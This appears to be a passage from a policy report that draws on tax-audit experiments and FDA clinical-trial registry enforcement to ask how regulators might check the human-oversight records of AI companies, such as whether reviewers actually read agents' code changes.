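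An audit might have this effect because it makes people expect another one, or because it shows them how much an auditor can find. In Denmark it probably did both. Officials contacted taxpayers only if something in the return looked wrong, so most people who learned of their audit did so because it had found a problem. But Kleven and colleagues point out that an audit can also show a taxpayer that the authority is worse at finding evasion than the taxpayer had feared. Similarly, an AI company whose reviewers approve changes without reading them could learn that its records will pass if an inspector goes through its log and finds nothing wrong.

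In 2008, about a month before the filing deadline, the authority also sent letters to randomly chosen employees. It told a third of the employees in the experiment that it would certainly audit their next return, and another third that it would audit half of their group. The rest received no letter. The authority left out the self-employed for administrative reasons.

By then the authority had sent everyone a return already filled in with third-party information, so any change a person made was self-reported. Among people who received no letter, 13.4% changed their return. The letters raised this to about 15%, and almost all of the additional changes increased taxable income. A letter saying an audit was certain had roughly twice the effect of one giving a 50% chance. The letters worked mainly on people who had not been audited the year before, possibly because the earlier audit had already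 alarmed the others.

The increase was less than two percentage points, even though half of the recipients were certain to be audited, partly because many employees had nothing to hide. Kleven and colleagues also stress that the letters raised the chance of an audit much more than the chance of detection, because auditors have little hard information about self-reported income.

### What American auditors miss

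The United States has a similar divide. Barry Johnson, former chief data and analytics officer at the federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), says in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that Americans report wages and salaries with 99% accuracy. He puts the net misreporting rate at about 55% for income that third parties report little or not at all, which includes some income from farms, rents and businesses with a single owner.

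These rates are old because they come from IRS audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS's projections for 2022 apply them to newer returns, and its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) states that this assumes compliance has not changed since the earlier years. An update was due in autumn 2025, but Johnson reports that the IRS delayed it. The 55% also includes honest mistakes. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office that serves Congress, notes that the IRS lacks the data to separate these clearly from deliberate evasion.

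The American figures, unlike the Danish ones, include an estimate of what auditors overlook. Some IRS examiners find more hidden income than others, so the IRS uses statistics to estimate what the best examiner would have found in every return, and adds the difference. This raises the estimate of tax that individuals fail to report from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. For sole proprietors, who own unincorporated businesses by themselves, the estimate rises from $34 billion to $80 billion.

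If the adjustment is right, the examiners found about 52% of the tax that individuals had failed to report, and about 43% of the tax that sole proprietors had failed to report. These percentages are among the few available estimates of something like d, although they are shares of dollars, not of cases. The examiners were also trained professionals checking numbers, often with bank statements and receipts. An inspector judging from a log whether a reviewer was paying attention would probably do worse.

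The adjustment could be wrong in either direction. It misses any type of evasion that fools every examiner, because that evasion would fool the imaginary best examiner too. If some examiners see evasion where there is none, the technique may adjust the other examiners' results towards that mistake. IRS officials told GAO that they did not know which error was larger, and that they could not check by auditing the same taxpayer twice. In one trial, the agency had regular examiners and specialists in very wealthy taxpayers look at the returns of people with more than $30 million in income. The two groups generally picked out different possible problems.

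Future estimates will be based on fewer audits. The IRS examined a random sample of about 45,000 returns for 2001 and 14,200 for 2015, and now expects to examine about 4,000 a year, a decline it blames on shrinking resources.

### Ecuador: an accurate total and a convenient cost

In Denmark, third-party reports covered almost everything that mattered on a tax return. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied companies in Ecuador, where the reports covered only part of the return. Companies there pay tax on their profit, which is revenue minus costs. The tax authority could calculate a minimum for a company's revenue by adding up the purchases its customers reported, card payments and some other records, but it knew much less about the company's costs.

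The authority had not used this information systematically before 2011, and companies seem to have known that. In 24% of tax returns, revenue was lower than third parties had reported. In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 companies to tell them that their revenue figure for an earlier year was too low and ask for a corrected return.

When the tax authority emailed companies about a false figure in their returns, only 19% sent in a new return in the first round, and 11% and 16% in the later two. Some emails never arrived, but the companies that did receive one had little to fear, because the law allowed prosecution for failing to amend a return only if an official had delivered the notice by hand. Even a high detection rate does not deter companies if a sanction never follows, and here usually nothing happened after the authority detected the false figure and told the company.

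The companies that did respond seem to have corrected only what they thought the authority could prove. In the first round, the authority did not say how large the mismatch was, and companies that raised their reported revenue did so by 36 cents for each dollar of mismatch. In the later rounds, when the email included the authority's own figure, the increase was 93 cents per dollar, and 36% of the companies that sent a new return matched the figure exactly.

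The companies that adjusted their revenue also reported 96 cents of new costs for every dollar of new revenue. Carrillo and colleagues reproduce a sample email in which a company had declared revenue of $190,500 and the authority had calculated $255,300, a difference of $64,800. If this company behaved like the average one that adjusted, it would have added about $60,000 of revenue and $58,000 of costs, so its taxable profit would have risen by only about $2,400. Companies most often entered the new costs on a line called "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

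Some of these costs may have been real ones that companies had earlier left out to look small. The authority chose whom to audit partly by looking for suspiciously low profits relative to revenue, so a company could attract less attention by leaving out both revenue and genuine costs. But 28% of the companies that received an email had originally reported no revenue at all, which is hard to explain as carelessness. The authority could not separate real costs from false ones without a full in-person audit, and third-party reports were supposed to save that expense.

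### Chile: records that only an audit would reveal

Danish officials receive third-party reports automatically. AI companies' records are usually not available this way, so evidence from Chile may be more relevant. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) reports two experiments there on value added tax (VAT), which a company pays on the difference between its sales and the cost of what it buys. Most companies kept their records in handwritten books, which the tax authority saw only during an audit.

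VAT gives businesses that trade with each other opposing interests in recording a sale. A bakery that buys flour wants a receipt because the purchase reduces its tax, while the mill would rather leave the sale out to avoid the tax on it. If the mill does so, an auditor can find the omission by comparing its books with the bakery's. But when the bakery sells bread to someone who has no use for a receipt, it can leave out the sale without contradicting anyone else's records.

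In the first experiment, the authority sent letters to more than 100,000 randomly chosen companies, warning of a higher chance of audit. VAT payments rose at once, but much less on sales between companies than on sales to final consumers. This suggests that the paper trail was already deterring companies from hiding sales to each other. An audit is more dangerous for a company that has hidden a sale that also appears in a customer's books, so if companies had been hiding both kinds of sale equally, the warning should have affected sales between companies more. Since it affected them less, companies had probably been hiding fewer of them.

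In Pomeranz's other experiment, the authority chose companies that it suspected of evasion and told a random half of them that an audit was coming. The companies' suppliers then paid more VAT, while their customers did not. This fits the incentives, because an auditor who checks a company's purchase records learns what its suppliers have sold. It also means that these suppliers had been paying too little until an audit seemed likely. Pomeranz concludes that the paper trail works only in combination with credible deterrence. Third-party records can therefore influence people even if the authority rarely reads them, as long as people believe it might.

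### Time stamps and reviews

An inspector can check only some parts of an AI company's oversight log, as with an Ecuadorian tax return. The firm that runs the company's sign-in service, or a customer whose software the agent changed, may be able to confirm the time stamps, but neither has a record of how carefully the reviewer thought about the code.

If inspectors started to question approvals that took two seconds, the company could give its reviewers more time, which is expensive, or have the software hold every approval for ten minutes, which costs almost nothing. With the delay, the time stamps would still be accurate, but the reviews would be no better. The company could also add a sentence to each entry, such as "the reviewer considered the security implications", which is about as hard to verify as "other administrative costs" on a tax return. If inspectors announced that anything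 under five minutes looked suspicious, the company would know how long a delay it needed. In Ecuador, companies that knew the tax authority's figure often reported exactly that figure.

The Chilean evidence is more encouraging, but it depends on the other party having an interest in the truth. A customer whose payment system an AI agent has damaged is in roughly that position, because it has good reason to keep its own record of what the agent did and no reason to protect the company that supplied the agent. A contractor whom the company pays to review code is not, since honestly reporting careless reviews could lose the contractor its business. When an agent works on the company's own systems, there may be no outside party at all. The company is then like the bakery selling bread over the counter, because nobody else has records that could contradict its own.

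The share of the record that outsiders can check also matters. Tax evasion in Denmark is low overall because third parties report nearly all income. If they reported only 5% of it, and people hid 15.8% of the rest (the Danish rate for positive self-reported items), auditors would find about 15% of all income missing. An oversight log is probably closer to this hypothetical case than to the real Danish one, because outsiders can confirm little of it beyond the time stamps.

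The comparison with tax does not hold here, because the quality of oversight is a matter of judgement, whereas income is a number. An employer and an employee can both know the exact salary, and if they report different amounts, at least one of them is wrong. Two experienced engineers could watch the same code review and disagree about whether it was careful, without either of them lying. A recording of the reviewer's screen would help them decide, but it would not give an inspector two figures to compare. The inspector would have to form an opinion, and the company could hire an expert who disagreed.

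Tests with planted errors would replace part of this judgement with a measurement, but that measurement would also be self-reported if the company ran the tests itself.

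## How taxpayers respond to audit risk and penalties

The inequality for false records assumes that companies calculate the expected sanction when deciding whether to lie. If the chance of inspection doubles, the expected sanction doubles, and some companies stop lying. Real people may instead react to a reminder that inspectors exist and ignore how often inspections happen. A regulator could then prevent much of the lying with a stern letter, and would gain little from extra inspections or larger fines.

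Tax authorities can test this by sending different letters to thousands of similar taxpayers and comparing what they pay afterwards.

### The Uruguayan letters

In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2017; journal version 2023), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. The firms paid an average of about $11,800 a year in tax, mostly VAT. They used paper invoices, which the authority could check only in an audit, so the firms had opportunities to evade.

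In August and September 2015, 16,392 of the firms received one of four letters, chosen at random. All four contained the same general text, and three added a message. The table compares each group's later VAT payments with those of firms that got the plain letter.

| Message added | Firms | Change in first year | Change in second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,064 | (comparison group) | (comparison group) |
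| The chance of an audit and the size of the penalty | 10,272 | +7.0% | About half as large, not significant |
| Evasion doubles the chance of an audit | 2,039 | +7.1% | About half as large |
| What the state could buy if evaders evaded 10% less | 2,017 | +5.1% | +0.4%, not significant |

By one estimate, Uruguayan firms evaded about 26% of the VAT they owed, so an increase of 7% is substantial.

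The researchers also tested whether the numbers in the letter mattered. They could not lie to firms about the risk, so for each firm they drew a random sample of 50 similar firms and quoted that sample's audit rate and average penalty. Small samples differ by luck, so one firm might read that its chance of an audit was 8% while a near-identical firm read 15%. The stated chance of an audit within three years ranged from 2% to 25%, and the stated penalty from 15% to 68% of the evaded tax.

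The audit probability and penalty stated in the letter made almost no difference to what firms paid. Each extra percentage point of audit probability changed VAT payments by −0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54% to +0.41%. Each extra percentage point of penalty changed them by −0.03%. The version of the Allingham–Sandmo model that Bergolo and colleagues prefer predicts increases of about 4.5% and 3.5%. Some firms probably skimmed or doubted the letter, but the results contradict the model even if firms adjusted their beliefs by only a tenth of what the letter implied.

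The letter also seems to have made firms think audits were less likely. In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no information about audits put their chance of one at 40.7% on average, when the true figure was about 11.7%. Firms that had received the statistics put their chance at 35.2%, yet they paid more tax than the others. This evidence is weaker than the payment data, because it comes from only about 500 firms and because a firm that has stopped evading may reasonably expect less attention from auditors.

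### Fear and its rivals

Bergolo and colleagues explain these results with the psychological theory of "risk as feelings". According to this theory, people who are afraid react to the bad outcome itself and neglect its probability. The threat of an audit can therefore frighten taxpayers without their estimating how likely an audit is.

They consider several other explanations. Perhaps firms normally forget about audits, and the letter reminded them of the risk. That would explain why payments rose while the perceived risk fell, but a reminder should wear off quickly, and the effect lasted for months. A reminder of a 25% risk should also have more effect than a reminder of a 2% risk. Or perhaps the person who opened the letter did not decide how much tax to pay. But about three-quarters of the firms had five employees or fewer, and the effect was similar in the smallest firms and the rest.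 Prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge risk, allows people to ignore differences between extremely small probabilities, but those in this study were not extremely small.

Fear fits the pattern better than the other explanations, but the evidence for it is indirect. The survey's audit questions asked firms to estimate probabilities and penalties, not how frightened they were. The letter about public spending also raised payments by 5.1% in the first year, even though it didn't mention audits. Much of the first-year effect could therefore come from receiving any pointed message from the tax authority, although only the audit messages seem to have affected payments into the second year.

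The numbers might also not have mattered for the simpler reason that evasion stayed profitable on average at every probability and penalty in the letters. In the Danish study's model, with ε at zero, a firm that cares only about average gains will evade as long as p × (1 + f) is below 1. Even the highest probability and the highest penalty in any of the letters give only 0.25 × 1.68, or 0.42, so such a firm had no reason to treat a probability of 15% differently from one of 8%. Bergolo and colleagues assume instead that owners dislike risk, which makes every increase in the probability matter. But that model on its own predicts that these firms would evade all their VAT. To match the real evasion rate, the preferred version adds a 58% chance of getting caught without an audit.

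The authority also tested larger audit probabilities on a separate group of 4,048 firms that it considered high-risk. It told half of them that they had a 25% chance of an audit in the following year and the other half that they had a 50% chance, and it committed to auditing at those rates. Bergolo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two halves and count this as further evidence that firms neglect probability. However, their estimate implies that the 50% group paid about 5% more than the 25% group, which is not much less than the effect of mentioning audit statistics in the main experiment. The confidence interval runs from a fall of under 2% to a rise of about 12%. These figures are far below what the model predicts, but they don't show that doubling a real risk has no effect.

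### Evidence that the size of the risk matters

Researchers can control the odds of an audit more tightly in a laboratory, where volunteers receive an income, decide how much to declare, and are sometimes audited. In a 1992 experiment by James Alm and co-authors, which Bergolo and colleagues describe, students declared more when audits were more likely or penalties were higher. But the responses were much smaller than the standard model predicts, and they were not statistically distinguishable from the near-zero responses in Uruguay. The students had less than $10 at stake.

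*Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) cites two reviews that pool many tax compliance experiments. Calvin Blackwell concluded in 2007 that higher penalties and a higher chance of audit both increase compliance. Alm and Antoine Malézieux found in 2020 that a higher chance of audit leads more people to comply, but seems to reduce how much the remaining evaders declare.

*Nudging tax compliance* (Di Bartolomeo, Fedeli and Papa, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of a message itself from the effect of a higher audit risk. The 192 participants made 32 decisions each. In some rounds, half of them received a reminder that everyone knew had no bearing on their chance of an audit. It reduced their probability of evading by about 16 percentage points. In other rounds, a message meant that the recipient's chance of an audit was 75% instead of 25%. Higher audit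 probabilities strongly deterred evasion, and the warning itself added little beyond that.

The fine in this experiment was 66% of the unpaid tax, so evasion stopped being profitable on average once the chance of an audit passed about 60%. Raising that chance from 25% to 75% crossed the threshold, whereas none of the Uruguayan letters did. People may respond little to a risk while cheating is clearly profitable, and respond more once it loses money on average. This could explain part of the disagreement, though neither study was designed to test it.

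Other field evidence is mixed. The Danish letters worked better when they told taxpayers that an audit was certain, but Bergolo and colleagues call the difference economically negligible. They also report that in a German experiment on a local church tax, messages giving a 10%, 20% or 50% chance of an audit had statistically indistinguishable effects, though enforcement of that tax was extremely lax.

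### When the threat of an audit lowered reported tax

In 1995, Minnesota ran a set of income tax experiments with about 47,000 taxpayers, according to the Minnesota Department of Revenue's *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (2011). The department tested better services, informational messages and a new tax form. In the best-known part, it wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen people to say that it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file.

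*Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001) compared taxpayers who received the letter with a control group that did not. Low- and middle-income taxpayers who received it paid more tax than they had the year before, relative to the control group. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade, and was not statistically significant among those who had no self-employment or farm income and did not pay estimated tax in instalments. So far, these results fit the Danish evidence on third-party reports.

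But among high earners who received the letter, reported tax fell sharply relative to the control group. Fear of an audit alone doesn't explain this, because a letter promising close examination should have made them report more.

An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, treats an audit as a negotiation. The return is the opening bid, and a low bid leaves the filer room to make concessions. Suppose a filer who owes $100,000 in tax is certain to be audited, but expects the examiner to find only half of whatever is missing and to add no fine. If the filer reports $90,000, the examiner finds another $5,000 and the final bill is $95,000. If the filer reports $70,000, the final bill is $85,000. Each extra dollar of tax left off the return saves the filer 50 cents, even with a certain audit.

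This explains why the certainty of an audit might fail to deter underreporting, but not why the letter would make a filer report less than before. The letter may have removed a reason for restraint. Someone who doesn't expect an audit has to worry that a very low figure will attract one, and that worry disappears once an audit is certain. The letter may also have sent wealthy people to accountants who found legal deductions they had missed. Either way, the result makes sense only if d, the detection probability, is well below 1, because a filer who expected the examiner to find everything would gain nothing by reporting a low figure.

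### How long the effect lasts

Antinyan and Asatryan pooled 270 estimates from 53 papers on experiments that sent letters to taxpayers. Without a letter, about 25% of taxpayers complied. A plain reminder raised this by 2.7 percentage points, and mentioning audits or fines raised it by another 3.2, to about 31%. Appeals to morality and similar messages added only 1.4 points to the effect of a reminder. But most of these estimates measure whether people paid or filed at all, not whether they truthfully reported how much they owed, and more than half come from people who were already late.

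The published estimates are probably also too high. Antinyan and Asatryan found signs that researchers report positive and statistically significant results more readily than other results. They cite a comparison of nudges in many fields, which found that the average effect in trials run by governments' own behavioural units was about one-sixth of that in academic trials.

In a shorter summary of their work, Antinyan and Asatryan write that letters become ineffective on average after a couple of months. In their regression, however, threats keep much of their effect. Mentioning audits or fines adds 3.8 points to the effect of a reminder in the first two months and 2.4 points later, although the decline is only weakly significant. Other messages have almost no effect after the first two months.

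Real audits can affect taxpayers for much longer. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied a British programme that selected more than 53,000 tax returns at random. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years. The extra tax over those years came to about £1,230 per audit, or 1.5 times what the audits themselves recovered.

The effect lasted longer for some types of income than for others. For pensions, about 80% of the peak effect remained six years later, while for self-employment income and dividends the effect was close to zero within three years of the peak. The estimates are noisy, but the pattern also held in eight of ten comparisons within groups of people who had two types of income.

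Advani and colleagues think the effect of an audit fades at different speeds for different types of income because of what the authority learns. A pension pays much the same every year, so once an auditor has established the amount, a lower figure next year looks suspicious. Self-employment income rises and falls, so a lower figure could be true. If audits only made people more afraid of another audit, the effect should have faded at the same speed for every type of income. Only people whose returns contained errors changed their behaviour, and they did so whether or not they had paid a penalty, which suggests that the penalty was not the main cause.

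Taxpayers also seem to learn from audits. Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, studied more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed people in Denmark and divided those with errors in their returns by whether tax officers thought the errors were deliberate. People judged to have made honest mistakes paid more tax afterwards, and over five years the increase came to 340% of the amount the audit had corrected. Those judged to be evading deliberately showed little or no lasting improvement. The officers may have misjudged some people's intentions, but a few mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The audits seem to have worked mainly by teaching people how to fill in the form.

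Audit quality also matters. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm, in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, found that audits that detected much of the undeclared income increased later compliance, while ineffective audits reduced it. American field data are consistent with this. In *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) used data on about 380,000 self-employed taxpayers to compare those audited by the IRS with similar taxpayers who were not. When face-to-face audits began before the taxpayer's next return, reported tax rose by an average of 42% over the next two years. Audits by mail at the same stage reduced reported tax by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second.

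A postal audit costs the IRS about $564, compared with $6,418 for an audit in person, and covers less. Most people who have had a postal audit say in surveys that they have never been audited. But the weakness of postal audits cannot be the whole explanation, because those that began after the taxpayer had filed the next return raised reported tax by 26% in the following year. Beer and colleagues do not know why the timing matters so much. The IRS did not choose these people at random, so hidden differences between the groups could have affected the results.

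Letters asking taxpayers to reconsider their claims can be about as cost-effective as audits. Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned Norwegian taxpayers with high self-reported deductions to receive either a postal audit or such a letter. The audit cost about five times as much as the letter and reduced deductions by about five times as much.

### A company with lawyers

None of these experiments involved a company with a legal department, so applying their results to large AI companies is inference. Clinical trial sponsors are a closer comparison, since some are large companies that receive official notices.

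The Uruguayan result is probably the least transferable to AI companies. Bergolo and colleagues excluded larger firms because a letter might never reach the person who decided how much tax to pay. The owner of a tiny firm can read the letter, get scared and immediately pay more. In a large AI company, a regulator's letter goes to lawyers, who work out how likely an inspection is and what it could cost. They also have better information than the Uruguayan owners, who overestimated the chance of an audit more than threefold. Tax authorities tend not to publicize audit rates, but the text of California's SB 53 is public and schedules no inspections. The standard economic model, which did badly in Uruguay, may therefore describe an AI company rather well, and reactive audits would then be a weak deterrent.

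Fear could still affect individuals inside the company. A reviewer who signs an approval, or a manager who tells reviewers to hurry, is more like the small-firm owner if the law can hold them personally liable. SB 53 imposes its civil penalties on the developer, so these people have less to fear.

Minnesota's high earners are a better guide to how an AI company might behave, because both have complicated affairs, can pay for advice, and may expect to bargain. The company could describe its oversight as favorably as it can defend, wait to see which claims the regulator questions, and then offer to improve its procedures. Inspecting more often would not do much to prevent this if inspectors usually settled for a promise. Better evidence would help more, because the company has less to bargain over once an inspector can prove what its reviewers did.

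Repeated dealings could also help the regulator. Suppose an inspector finds that a company has 12 reviewers who each handle 40 approvals a day. The company would then find it hard to claim 50 reviewers the next year without showing whom it had hired. The number of reviewers resembles a British pension, because one good inspection would limit what the company could say about it for years. How carefully the reviewers read is more like self-employment income, because it can change within weeks of the inspector leaving and the company can always say that it has improved. AI companies also change their models and working methods quickly, so even the number of reviewers needed may soon be out of date. An inspector who came only after an accident would often have no earlier figure to compare with the company's account.

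## Clinical trial registries: public duties and penalties that are rarely imposed

Drug companies are more like AI companies than small Uruguayan firms are. US law requires drug companies to publish records of their own tests in a clinical trial registry, a public database of medical experiments on people. Whoever runs a trial describes it near the start, including what it will measure, and adds a summary of the results after it ends. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. It listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

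The current duties come from the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026), a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, sets out the deadlines. The sponsor (the company, university or other body responsible for the trial) must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must normally submit results within a year of the primary completion date, the day researchers last examined or treated a patient for the trial's main outcome. A sponsor still seeking approval for its product can delay the results by up to two more years, and any sponsor can ask for an extension or a waiver. The law covers most later-stage trials of drugs and medical devices, but not phase 1 trials, which are small early tests, or most other studies on the registry.

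The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, enforces these duties in stages. It usually starts with a pre-notice, a letter telling the sponsor that results seem to be missing and that the agency will check again after 30 days. If the FDA then decides that the sponsor has broken the law, it must issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days to comply. After that, the FDA can seek a fine for each further day. The statute caps the fine at $10,000 a day, and *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, published in October 2025, gives the inflation-adjusted figure as $14,724 per study.

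At that rate, a year of fines for one trial would come to about $5.4 million. But according to a pre-notice that the FDA signed in March 2026, the daily fine starts only 30 days after a formal notice. For everything before that, the sponsor risks a single penalty of at most $10,000, also adjusted for inflation. A sponsor that is five years late can therefore wait for the formal notice, publish within 30 days, and owe no daily fine.

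### Eight notices and no fines

*Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The table of notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page has a column for fines, which was empty in July 2026.

The FDA sent a first wave of pre-notices in 2013 and 2014, followed by a long gap until 2020, according to Reshma Ramachandran, a Yale researcher who obtained the early ones through a freedom of information request (Craven, 2021, *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*). The agency had sent 58 by April 2021 and sent 174 more over the next five years, or about 35 a year. With more than 3,000 trials apparently overdue in 2026, a given overdue trial had little more than a 1% chance a year of prompting a pre-notice.

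The FDA (2024) defended this record in a letter to Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group that had asked for at least 250 pre-notices a year. Anyone can see an empty results field, but it is harder to tell whether the law required the sponsor to fill it. The agency wrote that no software can reliably identify which trials the law covers, so its staff must read confidential files on each one. Imposing a fine takes much more work, because the FDA has to gather evidence, choose witnesses and prove its case before an administrative law judge, and the sponsor can then appeal to a departmental board and a federal court. The agency preferred to spend its limited staff time where it expected the greatest benefit to public health.

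The letter also gives a reason to doubt how much site visits catch. Since 2017, FDA inspectors had checked for compliance with the registry rules during more than 430 inspections of sponsors, and they found few problems. By other counts from those years, results were missing for between a fifth and a third of the trials required to report them. Inspections and complaints together led to fewer than 5% of all pre-notices, and the agency found nearly all the cases it pursued by searching databases. Perhaps the inspectors visited the more diligent sponsors, though the FDA's own explanation is that sponsors usually fixed lapses quickly, without needing a letter.

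On 30 March 2026, the FDA emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers to ask for voluntary compliance on more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results or had not completed the registry's quality check. The FDA said its internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required to report them. The emails were automated, and the agency had not examined each trial, so some probably went to sponsors with a lawful reason for delay. An FDA spokesperson said that pre-notices, formal notices and fines could follow (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*).

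Nobody yet knows how well the emails worked. TranspariMED, a campaign group that had suggested the idea to the FDA, predicts in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* that sponsors will publish hundreds of missing results. It plans to request the list of recipients to check whether they do. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the petition for more pre-notices, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive".

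The FDA has kept sending individual letters. The pre-notice of March 2026 went to Duchesnay, a Canadian drug company, about a trial of a nausea medicine in pregnant adolescents. In November, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* that Duchesnay and another company, Addex, had received noncompliance letters in October. Duchesnay's letter was probably the formal notice. It came about seven months after the pre-notice, in which the FDA had said it would check again after 30 days.

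The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, think most lapses come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was supposed to submit the results. Lawyers have an obvious reason to be charitable to sponsors, but the Duchesnay case fits Wicks and Clissold's account better than Makary's. According to the FDA, the company entered results into the registry's submission system as recently as June 2022 but failed to complete the process, and a company determined to hide its results would be unlikely to enter them in a government database.

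### Letters, rankings and a fine in reserve

Most sponsors that receive an individual letter comply with it. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) examined the 57 pre-notices about missing results that the FDA had sent by April 2021. More than 90% of the recipients had submitted the results by that August. Of those that submitted after receiving the letter, half did so within about three weeks. All three sponsors that had received formal notices by then submitted their results within a month. One of them, an individual researcher, did so a day after the notice appeared online, according to the University of California, San Francisco.

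This is a far better response than the Ecuadorian tax authority got from its emails. There was no control group, and the earliest recipients had had eight years to comply. Still, a sponsor that has already missed its deadline is unlikely to publish three weeks after a letter by coincidence. The letter also changes the sponsor's incentives. Before it arrives, the chance of enforcement is about 1% a year. Afterwards, the FDA has named the trial, the missing results are hard to dispute, and the FDA needs to send only one more letter before it can impose a daily fine. The sponsor can usually avoid the fine easily, because it already has the results.

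Sponsors responded faster to formal notices than to pre-notices in the 32 cases that Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues analysed for Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (*Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, 2024). The sponsors may have feared the fine or embarrassment, since at the time the FDA published formal notices but kept pre-notices private. The agency began publishing pre-notices in December 2023 and the fine did not change, so comparing response times before and after that date would help to separate the two motives.

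Sponsors in general comply much less often than those that get letters. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) studied 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. They called compliance poor and not improving, and thought weak enforcement was the likely reason. Still, *The TrialsTracker*, a 2016 paper, cited a compliance rate of one in five, so on-time reporting had roughly doubled without anyone paying a fine.

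The share of trials with reported results has risen further since then. DeVito and colleagues promised to keep publishing figures for every sponsor, and their institute, the Bennett Institute in Oxford, still does so on *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that lists individual trials and ranks sponsors. TranspariMED gives the site's 2026 estimate of missing results as 21.5%, compared with 36% in the 2020 study. The website can't be credited with all of this improvement, because old trials have had six more years to report. That tends to raise the share that has reported at some point, even if sponsors of new trials are as late as ever.

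The legal duty may have some effect even when nobody enforces it. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, published in December 2025, found that 46% of 1,091 university trials had summary results on the registry. It compares this with 77% for trials under a legal or funder's mandate, and suggests that mandates raise reporting even without financial penalties. But the two groups differ in other ways. Companies run many of the trials that the law covers, and DeVito and colleagues had found that companies and sponsors with many trials were more likely to comply. A large drug company can employ someone full-time to meet these deadlines, while a university researcher may be filling in the form for the first time.

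The evidence for rankings is weaker. Healio's *Unpublished clinical trial results a violation of the covenant with participants* (2020) quotes a director of the Good Pharma Scorecard, which rates drug companies on transparency, as saying that about half of low-scoring companies improved within 30 days. A director is not the most neutral judge of the scorecard's effects, and the quotation gives no figure for unscored companies.

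The evidence of a change in sponsors' behavior is therefore strongest for individual letters. The fine is harder to assess, because if the threat of it works, it never has to be imposed. That threat may be why recipients take the letters seriously. But it gives sponsors little reason to report on time, because the daily fine cannot start until they have ignored at least one formal notice. Sending more letters would probably do more good than raising the fine.

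A state could copy most of this for AI at very little expense. An official in California can find out in an afternoon whether every large developer has published the framework that SB 53 requires, and write to any that has not. The FDA's record is much less encouraging about checking whether a framework is true. US law also forbids sponsors to submit false or misleading information to the registry. But of the 58 pre-notices that Ramachandran and colleagues obtained, 57 concerned missing results, one concerned a missing registration, and none concerned a false entry.

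### A plan with a date on it

Outsiders have nevertheless found many misleading reports of trials by using a feature of registries that has little to do with the FDA's enforcement. Suppose a company tests a heart drug that does nothing, and its researchers measure 20 outcomes. By the usual standard, each outcome has a 5% chance of seeming to show an effect by luck. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the data will therefore often be able to report an effect, even if every number in their paper is accurate.

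Registration lets outsiders see whether a sponsor has changed a trial's primary outcome, the one by which the trial will be judged. The sponsor names that outcome before the results are known, and the registry dates the entry and keeps the old version if the sponsor later edits it. Someone who reads "deaths within two years" in the registry and "hospital visits" in the paper can see that the plan changed, without access to the laboratory or patients' files. The sponsor wrote both documents, so neither is independent in the way that a bank's report to the tax authority is. But the sponsor does not control the registry's dates, which is enough to expose a switched outcome.

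In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked for the effect of this commitment in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, under an earlier and narrower law than the 2007 one, and researchers had registered the later trials but not the earlier ones.

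Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to present one of these as the main result, the success rate after 2000 might have looked much like the earlier rate.

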